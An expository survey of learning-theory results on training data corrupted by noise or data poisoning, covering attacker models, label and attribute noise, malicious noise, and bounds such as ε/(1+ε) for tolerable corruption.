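# Attacker models for corrupted training data: attacks on single features, whole rows, and classes at different rates

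## How an attacker model for training data is specified

A classifier is a rule that sorts cases into classes, such as emails into spam or not spam, or heartbeats into normal or irregular. In supervised learning, a program derives this rule from examples that come with answers. Some of those answers, or the measurements that go with them, may be wrong because annotators make mistakes, sensors fail, or an intruder alters records on purpose. Security researchers call deliberate alteration data poisoning. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (Blanc, Huang and colleagues, 2025) traces the theory of the problem to Leslie Valiant, who proposed the standard mathematical model of learning in 1984 and added malicious errors to it a year later.

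Every guarantee in this field limits the learned classifier's error to a stated amount, provided the attacker does no more than a stated amount of damage. The attacker model specifies this condition precisely. It states which parts of the training data the attacker may change, how many of them, and by how much, as well as what the attacker knows.

### The training table and the learner

The training data form a table in which each row is one example. A row holds the values of several features (measured properties, also called attributes) and a label, which is +1 for the positive class or −1 for the negative class. For example, a table with 100 rows and 10 features contains 1,000 feature values and 100 labels. Suppose 75 of the rows are positive and 25 are negative. *Resilient Linear Classification* (Park, Weimer and Lee, 2017) uses these class sizes to plot how much tampering different learning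 algorithms withstand. The unequal sizes matter because an attacker who changes ten rows alters only 10 percent of the table's rows, but those ten could be 40 percent of the negative rows.

Most of the theory concerns learners that use empirical risk minimization. Such a learner has a fixed set of candidate classifiers and picks the one with the lowest total loss on the training table. The natural loss is the 0-1 loss, which is 1 for a misclassified row and 0 for a correctly classified one. Minimizing it can be very slow. Diochnos (2026) proves in the survey chapter *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* that the problem is NP-hard even for rules as simple as "positive if features 1, 3 and 7 are all present".

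Practical methods such as support vector machines and logistic regression therefore minimize a convex loss, which is easier to optimize. A linear classifier computes a score h(x) from the features and predicts its sign, so the product t = y·h(x) is positive when the prediction is right. The hinge loss, used in support vector machines, is max(0, 1 − t). It grows without limit as a row moves further to the wrong side of the boundary. A row with t = −1,000 has a hinge loss of 1,001, about ten times the total for the other 99 rows if they all lay exactly on the boundary. The same row has a 0-1 loss of 1. An attacker who can move a single row very far therefore has a great deal of influence over a learner that minimizes the hinge loss, but very little over one that minimizes the 0-1 loss.

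The standard definition of success comes from probably approximately correct (PAC) learning. The learner receives a target accuracy ε and a confidence parameter δ. It succeeds if, with probability at least 1 − δ, it outputs a classifier whose error rate is below ε, whatever the distribution of the cases. Kearns and Vazirani's textbook chapter *Learning in the Presence of Noise* keeps this criterion for noisy training labels. The learner trains on rows with corrupted labels, but its error is measured against the true labels. It usually also receives an upper bound on the noise rate.

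"Error rate" can mean two things here. The overall error is the share of all cases that the classifier gets wrong. The worst-class error is the larger of the error rate on positives and the error rate on negatives. With 75 positives and 25 negatives,

overall error = 0.75 × (error on positives) + 0.25 × (error on negatives).

If a quarter of the rows are negative, a classifier that calls everything positive has an overall error of 25 percent and a worst-class error of 100 percent. A classifier with an overall error of 10 percent can still get 40 percent of the negatives wrong. If the worst-class error is 10 percent, the overall error is at most 10 percent. Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors* (1993), require an error below ε in both classes. Park and colleagues also use the worst-class error, but they compute it on the original training rows, before the tampering.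 A value of zero therefore means that the classifier fits the clean table perfectly, though it may still err on new cases.

### The choices in an attacker model

NIST (2025), the US standards institute, sorts attacks on machine learning by criteria that include the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Proofs about whole classifiers mostly omit goals. Park and colleagues specify what the attacker can change and what it knows, but not how it uses these powers, so their bounds cover any strategy. Goals matter when the guarantee concerns one prediction. Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning*, consider an attacker who wants to change the classification of one chosen test case. This attacker can alter only labels and knows only the family of classifiers in use. They prove that, even with these limits on the attacker, computing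 a dataset's robustness exactly is NP-complete for linear classifiers.

An attacker model specifies which parts of the training table can change. Some models let the attacker change only feature values, while others let the attacker replace entire rows. The corruptible rows may be chosen at random, or the attacker may pick them after looking at the table. The two classes may have the same corruption rate or different ones. A corrupted value may have to stay near the original (a body temperature of 37.0 becomes 37.2) or may take any value.

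Theorists tend to assume that the attacker knows a lot. Kearns and Li's attacker has unlimited computing power and knows the true rule, the distributions of the cases, the error rate and the internal state of the learning algorithm. The only things it does not know are the learner's future coin flips and the clean rows still to come. Park and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the algorithm and the whole table. Their example is a hospital whose devices send records to a central data centre, where an intruder might read everything but be able to alter only the records from devices with a particular flaw. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (2024) likewise assumes that the attacker has access to the data, their order, the model's initial parameters and the training settings.

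The attacker is granted this much because a guarantee against a strong attacker also holds against any weaker one, such as one who knows less. Impossibility results carry over in the opposite direction, because if a weak attacker can defeat every learner, so can any attacker with additional powers.

### Attack probability and attack budget

Suppose a theorem covers the corruption of 10 percent of the rows. This could refer to an attack probability of 0.1, where each row is independently open to corruption with that probability. In the 100-row example, ten rows are then open to corruption on average, with a standard deviation of three, and on average two or three of them are negative. It could also refer to an attack budget of ten rows, where the attacker chooses which rows to corrupt. All ten could then be among the 25 negatives. With an attack probability of 0.1, ten or more negatives would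 be open to corruption in fewer than one table in 10,000.

Diochnos uses this difference to separate noise from poisoning. Under noise, corruption happens while the data are being generated, and a random mechanism determines where the attacker can tamper. The attacker has no budget and cannot choose these opportunities, but it may be free to choose what to do with each one. Under poisoning, the attacker starts with a budget and selects its targets.

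Older names do not follow this distinction. In "nasty noise", the attacker sees the whole sample and chooses which rows to replace, so Diochnos counts it as poisoning. Blanc and colleagues' definition combines the two approaches. The number of rows follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in a series of coin tosses, and the attacker then picks the rows. Kearns and Li start from random opportunities but note that their results extend to an adversary who modifies a fixed fraction of the sample. They were thinking of bursts of errors from failing transmission equipment.

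Whether chance or the attacker selects the corruptible labels can have a very large effect on how much corruption a learner tolerates. Diochnos considers rules that label a string of bits according only to how many of its bits are 1. For such rules, empirical risk minimization amounts to a majority vote among the training rows with the same number of 1s. If each label independently becomes corruptible with some fixed probability below one half, and the attacker can flip only those labels, then with enough rows the correct label still wins the vote in every group that matters to the error rate. If the attacker can instead choose which labels to flip, up to a fixed share of the rows, it can select groups that together hold slightly more than a fraction ε of all cases and flip just over half of the labels in each. The learner then gets every case in those groups wrong, although the attacker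 has changed only slightly more than ε/2 of the rows. For a target error of 10 percent and a large sample of long strings, the tolerable share of corruptible labels drops from just under 50 percent to about 5 percent.

### The 2017 taxonomy

Park and colleagues sorted the error models in the earlier literature into five types, two for labels and three for features.

| Type of error | What changes | Assumption about rates |
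|---|---|---|
| Class-independent label errors (random classification noise) | The label | Same probability for positive and negative rows |
| Class-dependent label errors (class-conditional label noise) | The label | One probability for each class |
| Uniform attribute errors (uniform attribute noise) | Individual feature values | Same probability for every feature |
| Product attribute errors (product attribute noise) | Individual feature values | A separate probability for each feature |
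| Malicious errors (malicious noise) | The whole feature vector, in any way | Same probability for positive and negative rows |

The attribute models come from work on binary features. Goldman and Sloane (1992), in *Can PAC Learning Algorithms Tolerate Random Attribute Noise?*, define them as purely random noise that flips each value independently and leaves the labels correct.

Malicious errors appear under features because in Kearns and Li's original set-up, the learner asks for either a positive or a negative example. When an error occurs on a request for a positive example, the adversary returns any point it likes, so the request fixes the label and only the features are corrupt. The adversary can still imitate a label error by returning a typical negative case. Both kinds of request fail at the same rate. Diochnos and Blanc and colleagues both instead let the malicious attacker replace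 a row's features and label together.

Park and colleagues object to using the same corruption rate for both classes, because an attacker who understands the system has no reason to corrupt positives and negatives equally often. They replace the single rate with their bounded feature attack, which sets separate limits for the two classes. They also object to the attribute models, because these fit a physical system only if each column of the table depends on a single sensor. In cars and medical devices, one feature often combines readings from several sensors.

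The taxonomy is useful mainly for describing rates. In all five models the corrupted positions are random, so the table doesn't cover poisoning in Diochnos's sense. None of the models limits how much corruption can change a value.

### Three meanings of "bounded"

The word "bounded" appears throughout this literature, and researchers use it for three different restrictions.

The bounded feature attack of Park and colleagues limits how many rows an attacker can change, but not how far it can move each one. In the 100-row example, an attacker might be able to change at most five positive and five negative rows.

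In work on certified robustness, which computes guarantees for a particular model and dataset, "bounded" refers to the size of each change. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) measures a bounded change to the features by the largest shift in any single value, so a limit of 0.1 means that no feature value in a row may move by more than 0.1. The paper calls an attack "unbounded" if it replaces up to n rows with unrelated points, so the kind of attack that Park and colleagues call bounded would count as unbounded here. The replacement points must still lie within a fixed range for the computation to be possible, but that range does not depend on the rows being replaced and can cover every value that the features can physically take.

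Models of label noise limit the probability that each label is wrong, so any number of labels in a given table may turn out wrong. Under Massart noise, which Diochnos describes, this probability varies from case to case, since some images are harder to label than others, but it never exceeds a known limit below one half.

A result for one of these restrictions has little bearing on the others. *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) contrasts small changes to all training rows with unlimited changes to a few. An attacker who shifts all 100 rows by 0.1 exceeds a limit of ten rows, and one who shifts a single row by 1,000 exceeds a limit of 0.1 on each value. Neither attacker is stronger than the other, so a guarantee against one does not cover the other.

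### Why some corruption defeats every learner

Most impossibility results in the field rest on one argument, which Kearns and Li call the method of induced distributions. Suppose there are two possible truths, and the attacker can corrupt the data so that the learner sees the same distribution of tables under both. The learner's output then cannot depend on which truth holds. If no classifier has an error below ε under both truths, the learner's probabilities of achieving such an error under each truth add up to at most 1, so it fails at least half the time under at least one of them. More data does not help, because it is equally ambiguous, and neither does more computing power.

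The simplest case is label noise at a rate of one half. Every label is then a fair coin flip, as the chapter *Learning in the Presence of Noise* points out, so a rule and its opposite produce the same data.

A budget gives the attacker more options. In the 100-row example, if ten of the 25 negative rows have identical feature values, the attacker can change the labels of five of them to positive. Five of the ten rows are then labeled positive and five negative. The table would be the same if all ten had truly been positive and the attacker had changed the other five labels to negative. A classifier must give identical rows the same label, so either choice is wrong for all ten rows in one of these two cases. Five changed labels therefore make an overall error of 10 percent unavoidable in the worst case. If the ten rows are truly negative and the classifier labels them positive, the worst-class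 error is 40 percent.

Random selection makes this harder for an attacker who can only relabel, because the coin will rarely select five of those particular ten rows. An attacker who can replace whole rows doesn't need those ten, because it can turn any selected row into a contradictory copy of a disputed case. Kearns and Li used this to prove that no learner tolerates malicious noise at a rate of ε/(1 + ε) or more.

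The argument depends on the candidate classifiers and on the distribution of the cases. Both truths must be possible, and the cases on which they differ must have enough probability to raise the error to ε. In distribution-free learning, the person writing the proof may choose a distribution that gives those cases enough probability, and Diochnos calls such distributions pathological. The argument can fail on real tables. Suppose the true rule is linear and the ten disputed rows lie in the middle of the other 15 negatives. No linear classifier can label the ten positive without also misclassifying at least one of the 15. The true rule then differs from the corrupted table on five rows, and any linear rule that labels the ten positive differs on at least six, so empirical risk minimization with the 0-1 loss classifies all 100 rows correctly.

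## Random errors in individual features

A sensor can misread one measurement while the rest of the row, including the label, stays correct. For some learners, such errors are worse than wrong labels, though they may seem milder. How much of this noise a learner can tolerate depends mostly on whether all features have the same error rate and, if not, on whether the learner is given each feature's rate.

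### The noise models and the measure of accuracy

The theory treats every feature as a bit, which is 1 if a property is present and 0 if it is absent. An unknown distribution produces a clean case x with n features, and the true rule c labels it c(x). Noise then flips each feature i with probability pᵢ, independently of the other flips and of the case itself. The learner receives the noisy features together with the correct label c(x). The pᵢ are all equal under uniform attribute noise and can differ under product attribute noise. Most results assume rates below one half, because a feature that flips half the time carries no information about its original value.

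The learner never sees a clean case, but it has to find a rule that agrees with c on all but a fraction ε of clean cases. In *List Learning with Attribute Noise*, Cheraghchi, Grigorescu and colleagues (2020) argue that this standard suits a scientist who wants the true relation behind imperfect records. Someone who only wants to make predictions from the same faulty instruments can often treat the problem as label noise, which is much easier.

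The conference version of *List Learning with Attribute Noise* (2021) adds an example from group testing. A laboratory mixes specimens into pools and tests each pool, which comes out positive if it contains at least one defective specimen. Each row is a pool, each feature records whether a particular specimen went into it, and the label is the test result. A specimen that is too dilute to register acts like a flipped feature. The laboratory wants to know which specimens are defective, so it needs the rule for clean pools. (The fit is loose, since dilution can hide a specimen but cannot add one.)

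### Why the best fit can be the wrong rule

Empirical risk minimization with the 0-1 loss tolerates random label noise at any rate below one half. It does much worse when the features are noisy, even if every feature has the same noise rate.

Suppose that, in 1,000 cases with a single feature, 900 have the feature and a positive label, and the other 100 lack it and have a negative label. The true rule is "positive if the feature is present". If the feature is flipped with probability 15 percent in each case, then on average 135 positive rows appear without it and 15 negative rows appear with it. The true rule then disagrees with 150 training rows, while "everything is positive" disagrees with only 100. The learner therefore picks "everything is positive", which is wrong on every negative case, or 10 percent of the clean data. However, if the rule will be applied to the noisy feature, "everything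 is positive" is the better rule.

More data would not help, because the proportions stay the same. In general, if a fraction ε of the cases are negative and the feature flips at rate p, the true rule fails to match a fraction p of the rows and its rival fails to match a fraction ε, so the true rule fits better only if p is below ε. Sloan (1989), in *Computational Learning Theory*, proved this limit for every class of rules that contains two rules differing on exactly one combination of feature values, which includes most of the common Boolean classes. He found the result surprising because J. R. Quinlan's experiments had shown less damage from feature noise than from label noise. He suggested that the difference arises because PAC learning requires success on the worst possible distribution of cases. In the example, negative cases are just rare enough for the noise to obscure them.

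### A shared rate that the learner does not know

The noisy table in this example still holds enough information to find the true rule. Suppose a feature is absent in a share q of the clean rows with a given label. After noise at rate p, it appears absent in a share

p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q = p + (1 − 2p)q.

A learner that knows the error rate p can solve for q, the fraction of clean rows in which the feature is absent. The feature appears absent in 135 of the 900 positive rows, or 15 percent, which gives q = 0, so it is always present in clean positives. It appears absent in 85 of the 100 negative rows, which gives q = 1, so it is never present in clean negatives.

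*Learning K-DNF with Noise in the Attributes* (Shackelford and Volper, 1988) gave the first efficient algorithm for data in which every feature has the same, known error rate. The algorithm learns k-DNF formulas, which are rules of the form "at least one of these combinations holds", where each combination involves at most k features. Sloan notes that this approach works at any rate below one half but needs the exact rate, not just an upper bound.

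Goldman and Sloane removed this requirement for conjunctions, which are rules such as "features 1 and 2 are both present". (Sloane is the same Robert Sloan, whose name is spelled with an e in their 1992 report.) Their algorithm learns conjunctions at any uniform rate below one half without being told the rate, because it can estimate the rate from the positive rows.

A conjunction is a list of requirements, each of the form "feature i is present" or "feature i is absent". Every clean positive case meets all of them, so q = 0 for each requirement in the true rule. In the noisy table, each of these requirements therefore appears to fail in exactly a share p of the positive rows. Any other requirement appears to fail in a share p + (1 − 2p)q, which cannot be lower than p. The lowest failure rate among all candidates is therefore the noise rate, and the learner can keep every requirement that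 has this rate. Some of them may not belong to the true rule, but keeping them causes no errors, because all clean positives meet them and every clean negative already fails a requirement in the true rule.

Suppose the true rule requires features 1 and 2, feature 3 is absent in 30 percent of the clean positives, and the noise rate is 20 percent. Features 1 and 2 then each appear absent in 20 percent of the positive rows, and feature 3 in 38 percent. At a noise rate of 45 percent, these figures rise to 45 percent and 48 percent. Feature 3 still appears absent more often, but the gap has shrunk from 18 percentage points to three, so the learner needs roughly 36 times as many rows to detect it reliably.

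### Separate unknown rates and the two-epsilon limit

This method fails when each feature has its own unknown noise rate, because a feature's failure rate among the positives is then not enough to tell noise from real absence. Goldman and Sloane proved that no other method works in this case either, except at very low noise rates. Their proof applies the method of induced distributions from the previous section to two features and two possible truths.

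In this example, the two features agree in 80 percent of clean cases. Out of 1,000 cases, 400 have both features, 400 have neither, 100 have only feature 1 and 100 have only feature 2. One possibility is that feature 1 determines the label and flips with probability 20 percent, while feature 2 has no noise. The other is that the two features swap roles. The table shows the average numbers of positive rows, out of 500, that the learner would see and where they come from.

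| Observed features | If feature 1 determines the label | If feature 2 determines the label |
|---|---|---|
| Both present | 320, unchanged | 320, unchanged |
| Only feature 1 present | 80, unchanged | 80, which had both features |
| Only feature 2 present | 80, which had both features | 80, unchanged |
| Neither present | 20, which had only feature 1 | 20, which had only feature 2 |

The counts are identical, and so are those for the negative rows. In both situations, each observed feature disagrees with the label 20 percent of the time, independently of the other feature, so no amount of data can show which feature determines the label.

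The two possible rules give opposite labels to the 200 clean cases in which only one feature is present, so any label the learner gives such a case is wrong under one of the rules. The learner's errors under the two rules therefore add up to at least 200 cases, and under at least one rule it misclassifies 100 or more, which is at least 10 percent of all cases. The learner cannot guarantee a target accuracy of 10 percent, which requires an error rate below 10 percent whichever rule is true.

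The same calculation works for any rate v. If the features disagree in a fraction v of clean cases and the label-determining feature flips at rate v, the errors under the two truths add up to at least v, so one of them is at least v/2. Keeping the error below ε under both truths therefore requires v < 2ε.

The worst-class error is higher still in this example. A rule that looks only at these two features must give each combination a fixed label, so for at least one choice of which feature determines the true label, it gets at least 20 percent of the positives or 20 percent of the negatives wrong. For instance, the rule "positive if both features are present" misses 100 of the 500 positives whichever feature determines the label.

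Goldman and Sloane describe product noise as nearly as harmful as malicious noise. For a target error rate ε of 10 percent, the limits are 20 percent for product noise and about 9 percent for malicious noise. These limits differ only by a factor of about two, even though product noise is random and leaves every label correct, while a malicious adversary can replace whole rows. The product noise limit of 2ε is only an upper bound, and a learner may fail well below it. According to Cheraghchi and colleagues, the simple method of trying every conjunction of at most k features works only up to a noise rate of ε/(2k), or 2.5 percent for two features and the same ε.

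The construction works only if the two features flip at different rates. If both flipped 20 percent of the time and feature 1 determined the label, feature 1 would disagree with the label in 20 percent of rows and feature 2 in 32 percent, so the learner could tell them apart.

### What a learner can do with known rates

Knowing the rates removes the ambiguity, because the two possible truths come with different rates. If the learner knows that feature 1 flips 20 percent of the time and feature 2 never does, only one of those truths is possible. The correction formula gives the same answer. Both features appear absent in 20 percent of the positive rows. Noise explains all of these absences for feature 1, so q = 0, and none of them for feature 2, so q = 0.2. Feature 2 therefore cannot be a requirement of the true rule.

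*On Learning from Noisy and Incomplete Examples* (Decatur and Gennaro, 1995) gives efficient algorithms for learning conjunctions and k-DNF formulas under product noise with known rates. The algorithms use statistical queries, which return proportions, such as the share of rows that are positive and lack feature 3, instead of individual rows. An algorithm designer can replace each noisy proportion with a corrected one. *Efficient Learning from Faulty Data* (Decatur, 1995) generalizes this into a procedure that converts statistical-query algorithms into algorithms that tolerate feature noise.

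The correction magnifies sampling error more when a query involves more features. Each feature with flip rate p can multiply the strength of a joint pattern by as little as 1 − 2p, and the learner has to divide by the product of these factors, which magnifies the sampling error too. At a flip rate of 20 percent, the magnification can reach about 1.7 for one feature, 165 for ten, and more than 100 billion for 50. In *On Restricted-Focus-of-Attention Learnability of Boolean Functions*, Birkendorf, Dichterman and colleagues therefore state the result for queries that depend on a logarithmic number of features. They conclude that an algorithm that looks at only that many features of each row can tolerate label noise and feature noise at the same time.

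It matters whether the learner knows the rates themselves or only an upper bound on them. Bshouty, Jackson and Tamon (2001), in *Uniform-Distribution Attribute Noise Learnability*, remark in passing that an upper bound would also suffice for Decatur and Gennaro's result. However, an upper bound cannot suffice at rates of 2ε or more if the distribution of cases is arbitrary. In the two-feature example, both features have a rate of at most 20 percent under either possible truth, so this bound does not help the learner choose between the two.

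Someone could measure each feature's error rate by checking its sensor against a reliable reference. If the assumed rate is off by a few points, the correction will be wrong. For example, if the true rate is 20 percent but the assumed rate is 15 percent, a feature present in every clean positive would seem to be absent in 7 percent of them.

### When every combination of features is equally likely

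Goldman and Sloane's argument requires two features that are imperfect copies of each other. Bshouty and colleagues rule out such copies by assuming that clean cases are drawn from the uniform distribution, so all 2ⁿ combinations of feature values are equally likely and the features are independent. If feature 1 determined the label and flipped 20 percent of the time, it would still match the label in 80 percent of rows, while feature 2 would match it in only half. The learner could identify feature 1 without knowing the exact flip rate, as long as it knew the rate was below one half.

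Without such a limit, the learner cannot succeed even here if the noise is unknown. Bshouty and colleagues compare a case where the correct rule is "feature i is present" and there is no noise with one where the correct rule is "feature i is absent" and noise always flips feature i. The learner sees the same data in both cases, so it cannot tell which rule is correct, even though the two rules disagree on every example.

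The noise is otherwise almost unrestricted. Flips in different features may be correlated, as long as they do not depend on the clean row. Flipping bits in a uniformly random row produces another uniformly random row, so a noisy row with its correct label has the same distribution as a clean row x with the label of a randomly flipped copy of x. The analysis can therefore treat feature noise as a kind of label noise whose rate varies from row to row.

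Two rules are then hard to tell apart if they give similar labels on average once the noise has acted. Bshouty and colleagues measure this with the noisy distance. For rules f and g with labels of +1 and −1, and a random pattern of flips a, it is

Δ(f, g) = ½ · E over x of | E over a of [ f(x with flips a) − g(x with flips a) ] |.

Without noise, the noisy distance between two rules is the share of cases on which they differ. A learner provably needs a number of rows at least proportional to 1/Δ, where Δ is the smallest noisy distance between any two rules that differ on more than a fraction ε of cases.

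Parity rules have very small noisy distances. A parity rule is positive if an odd number of its chosen features are present, so a single flip among them reverses the label. Two different parity rules on 50 features each disagree on half of all clean cases, but if every feature flips 10 percent of the time, their noisy distance is ½ × 0.8⁵⁰, or about 0.000007. The bound then requires on the order of 140,000 rows, and about 10 billion for parity rules on 100 features. Bshouty and colleagues conclude that no learner can learn the class of all parity rules from a reasonable number of rows unless the noise is concentrated on a few patterns of flips, even if the learner knows the noise distribution.

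The obstacle here is the number of rows needed, whereas the two-epsilon limit arises because the data do not contain the answer. Arpe (2006), in *Learning Concepts with Few Unknown Relevant Attributes from Noisy Data*, proved that under uniform inputs and known noise, a class is learnable exactly when every two rules that differ on more than ε of the cases have a positive noisy distance. Parity rules meet this condition at any noise rate below one half, so a learner can find them with enough rows, unlike in the two-feature example, where even infinitely many rows are not enough. However, the number of rows needed to learn parity rules grows exponentially with the number of features.

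Other rules, such as monotone rules, hold up much better under uniform inputs. In a monotone rule, adding a feature can never turn a positive case negative. Every such rule agrees somewhat more often than chance with at least one of "always positive", "always negative" and a majority vote over the features. Feature noise doesn't change the labels, so the learner can count them to check whether either constant answer is accurate enough, and use the majority vote if neither is. Bshouty and colleagues note that this works under arbitrary and unknown noise, although the resulting rule may be only slightly better than guessing.

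For known noise, they also adapt a standard family of algorithms that learn a rule by estimating its correlations with many small parity rules. A margin note in the copy on the website of Duquesne University, Jackson's employer, marks one step of this proof as flawed, because the required number of rows may grow faster than the theorem allows if the noise nearly erases one of the correlations. This problem does not affect their main application, shallow logic circuits with low noise rates, because every relevant correlation there remains large enough to measure.

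*Uniform-Distribution Learnability of Noisy Linear Threshold Functions with Restricted Focus of Attention* presents algorithms that learn linear rules from only a small part of each row and predict slightly better than chance. They tolerate essentially the highest possible rate of unknown feature noise, but only a rate on the order of 1/√n for malicious noise, where n is the number of features. With 10,000 features, 1/√n is 1 percent. So when inputs are uniformly distributed, random feature errors are no longer nearly as harmful as malicious ones.

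### Lists of candidate rules

If the data fit two rules equally well, a learner could report both. Cheraghchi and colleagues developed this idea into list learning, in which the learner outputs several candidate rules and succeeds if at least one has an error below ε. In the two-feature example, a list containing "feature 1" and "feature 2" is enough. A scientist could then run further experiments to choose between them.

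The list can become very long. Cheraghchi and colleagues arrange n features in pairs. In each pair, one feature belongs to the true rule and is noisy, and the other is an imperfect copy without noise. A learner cannot tell from the data which is which, so n/2 pairs allow 2^(n/2) possible rules. For parity rules, most of these differ so much that no single candidate can be close to more than a small fraction of them. At any fixed positive noise rate and any target accuracy below about 25 percent, the list needs at least 2^(n/14) candidates, which is more than a million for 280 features. Majority votes over half of the features also need exponentially long lists if ε is below a constant times the square root of the noise rate. These bounds hold for candidates of any form, so they also apply to richer classes that contain majority votes, such as linear threshold rules.

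For conjunctions of k features, they proved that at a noise rate of 1/k, the list must contain at least 2^(k/100) candidates, provided that 1/k is more than eight times ε. This bound is exponential in k but grows slowly, from two candidates at 100 features to about a million at 2,000.

The positive result concerns sparse conjunctions, which involve only a few of the available features. Each feature can have its own unknown error rate, as long as every rate is below one half by some margin γ. The clean features must also be pairwise independent, meaning that knowing one feature's value doesn't help predict any other single feature.

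The algorithm first discards pairs of features that are correlated among the positive rows. Every feature in the true conjunction is present in every clean positive, so these features vary among the positives only because of noise, which is independent across features. Next, the algorithm compares how often each remaining feature appears in positive and in negative rows. For a feature in the conjunction, this difference equals (1 − 2pᵢ) times the share of clean negatives that lack the feature. If the difference is tiny, the feature is almost always present, and omitting it changes the rule little. Cheraghchi and colleagues prove that only a limited number of features pass both tests, and the algorithm lists every small combination of them.

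The main achievement is that the number of features that can pass does not depend on n, but the guarantee is far from practical. The bound on the running time contains the factor (32k²/(ε⁵γ²))ᵏ. For conjunctions of two features, a target error of 10 percent and noise rates below 25 percent, the factor is about 4 × 10¹⁶. With 1,000 features there are only about 2 million such conjunctions, including those with negated features, so a learner could list them all.

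Pairwise independence is also a strong condition. It rules out the imperfect copies that produce the two-epsilon limit, and medical or sensor data usually contain many correlated features. The 2020 paper left open whether sparse conjunctions have short lists without this condition, and whether other rules with few relevant features do.

### One sensor per column

Park and colleagues object that these models would require each column to depend on a single sensor. Their objection covers two situations that affect the proofs differently.

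In the first situation, one column draws on several sensors. Suppose two sensors each misread 10 percent of the time, and a feature records whether at least one of them detects a signal. If neither should detect a signal, the feature is wrong 19 percent of the time. If both should, it is wrong only 1 percent of the time, because both have to fail. The flip rate therefore depends on the clean case, which neither uniform nor product noise allows. But a feature that records whether the two sensors disagree flips 18 percent of the time, whatever the clean case is. Park and colleagues' condition is therefore somewhat too strict, because a column can combine sensors as long as its overall flip rate stays constant.

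In the second situation, one sensor feeds several columns, so their errors occur together. The method for conjunctions with a shared rate still works, because it examines one feature at a time and the correlation doesn't change how often each feature flips. The list-learning algorithm fails, however. If two features of the true conjunction always flip together 20 percent of the time, both appear present in 80 percent of the positive rows, where independent flips would give 64 percent. The algorithm discards both features because of this correlation. Corrections for known rates also give wrong results when a query involves both features, unless the learner knows how the errors are related. The uniform-input theory of Bshouty and colleagues does allow correlated flips, so the objection does not apply to every model of feature noise.

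More fundamentally, the proofs above assume random flips, but an intruder who controls a sensor can choose when it errs. Adversarial versions are harder. In *Corrigendum to Types of Noise in Data for Concept Learning*, Sloan (1992) withdrew an algorithm he had proposed for malicious errors in features.

Park and colleagues' own model avoids questions about sensors by counting corrupted rows, regardless of how many features change in each. This suits an intruder who tampers with a few records, but it poorly describes small errors spread across the whole table. In a table with 100 rows and 10 features, independent flips at a rate of 10 percent change about 100 of the 1,000 feature values but leave only about 35 rows untouched. A guarantee based on the number of corrupted rows would therefore have to hold with about 65 rows corrupted.

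## Arbitrary replacement of rows selected at random

An intruder who gains control of a record can usually change every value in it. The malicious noise model describes such an attacker, who can replace the features and label of a row with anything, but only in rows selected at random. An attacker who can change only the labels of those rows does far less damage.

### How malicious noise produces a table

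Each row of the table arises in three steps:

1. A clean case comes from a fixed distribution, and the true rule gives it the correct label.
2. A coin lands heads with probability r, the noise rate, whatever the case is and however earlier tosses came out.
3. After tails, the learner receives the clean row. After heads, the attacker hands over any row it likes.

The attacker may leave a selected row unchanged, so an attacker with rate r can imitate one with any lower rate. It cannot choose which rows are selected, as it could under nasty noise, but it remembers all earlier rows and can adapt each replacement to them. The rows are therefore not independent draws from one distribution. *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025) identifies this as the difference from agnostic learning, where cases and labels may follow any joint distribution that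 stays the same for every row.

Rows are selected at random regardless of class, but the attacker can choose the labels of the replacements. Suppose 100 rows are drawn from a population that is 75 percent positive, and r is 10 percent. On average, 67.5 clean positives and 22.5 clean negatives remain, along with ten replacements. If the attacker labels all the replacements negative, they make up about 31 percent of the rows labeled negative.

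### The highest tolerable rate

Kearns and Li proved the basic limit, and Diochnos gives a version of their proof for a single stream of rows. It needs only two cases, u and v. Case u makes up 1 − ε of the clean data, and v makes up the remaining ε. The two possible true labelings both label u positive, but one labels v positive and the other labels it negative. A learner that gets v wrong has an error of at least ε, so it misses the target of an error below ε.

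Whenever the coin lands heads, the attacker returns v with the wrong label. The learner then sees

- u with its correct label, with probability (1 − r)(1 − ε),
- v with its correct label, with probability (1 − r)ε,
- v with the wrong label, with probability r.

If (1 − r)ε = r, case v carries each label equally often. Solving for r gives

r = ε/(1 + ε).

For a target of 10 percent, this is 1/11, or about 9.1 percent. The table shows the average counts in 1,100 rows at that rate.

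| Observed row | If v is truly positive | If v is truly negative |
|---|---|---|
| u, labeled positive | 900 clean | 900 clean |
| v, labeled positive | 100 clean | 100 from the attacker |
| v, labeled negative | 100 from the attacker | 100 clean |

The counts match under both truths, and because every row arises by the same random process, the probabilities of whole tables match too. A learner that labels v correctly with probability 1 − δ under one truth therefore labels it incorrectly with probability 1 − δ under the other. At rates above ε/(1 + ε), the attacker tosses a second coin to decide which opportunities to use, which lowers the effective rate to ε/(1 + ε).

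The proof works for any class of rules in which two rules agree on one case and disagree on another. Conjunctions meet this condition. For example, "features 1 to 9 are all present" and "features 1 to 10 are all present" agree on the case with all ten features and disagree on the case that lacks only the tenth. The proof does not cover a class that contains only one rule and its opposite. Those two rules differ on every case, so the attacker would have to counter the evidence from every clean row, and a majority count finds the right rule at any replacement rate below one half.

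The same calculation gives the error that a learner must accept at a known noise rate. If the attacker reaches a fraction r of the rows, it can dispute a case with probability r/(1 − r), so no learner can guarantee an error below

r/(1 − r).

At a replacement rate of 10 percent, this error is 11.1 percent. It rises to 25 percent at a rate of 20 percent, and to 50 percent, which is no better than guessing, at a rate of one third.

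### What minimizing disagreements achieves

With enough data, empirical risk minimization with the 0-1 loss gets arbitrarily close to this bound. The true rule disagrees only with replaced rows, which are at most a fraction r of the table. In a large table, a rule with error e on clean cases disagrees with a fraction e of the clean rows, which make up 1 − r of the table. The learner picks a rule with the fewest disagreements, so its error satisfies e(1 − r) ≤ r, or e ≤ r/(1 − r).

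This guarantee covers only the overall error. If a quarter of the cases are negative and r is 10 percent, the learner could still misclassify 44 percent of the negatives.

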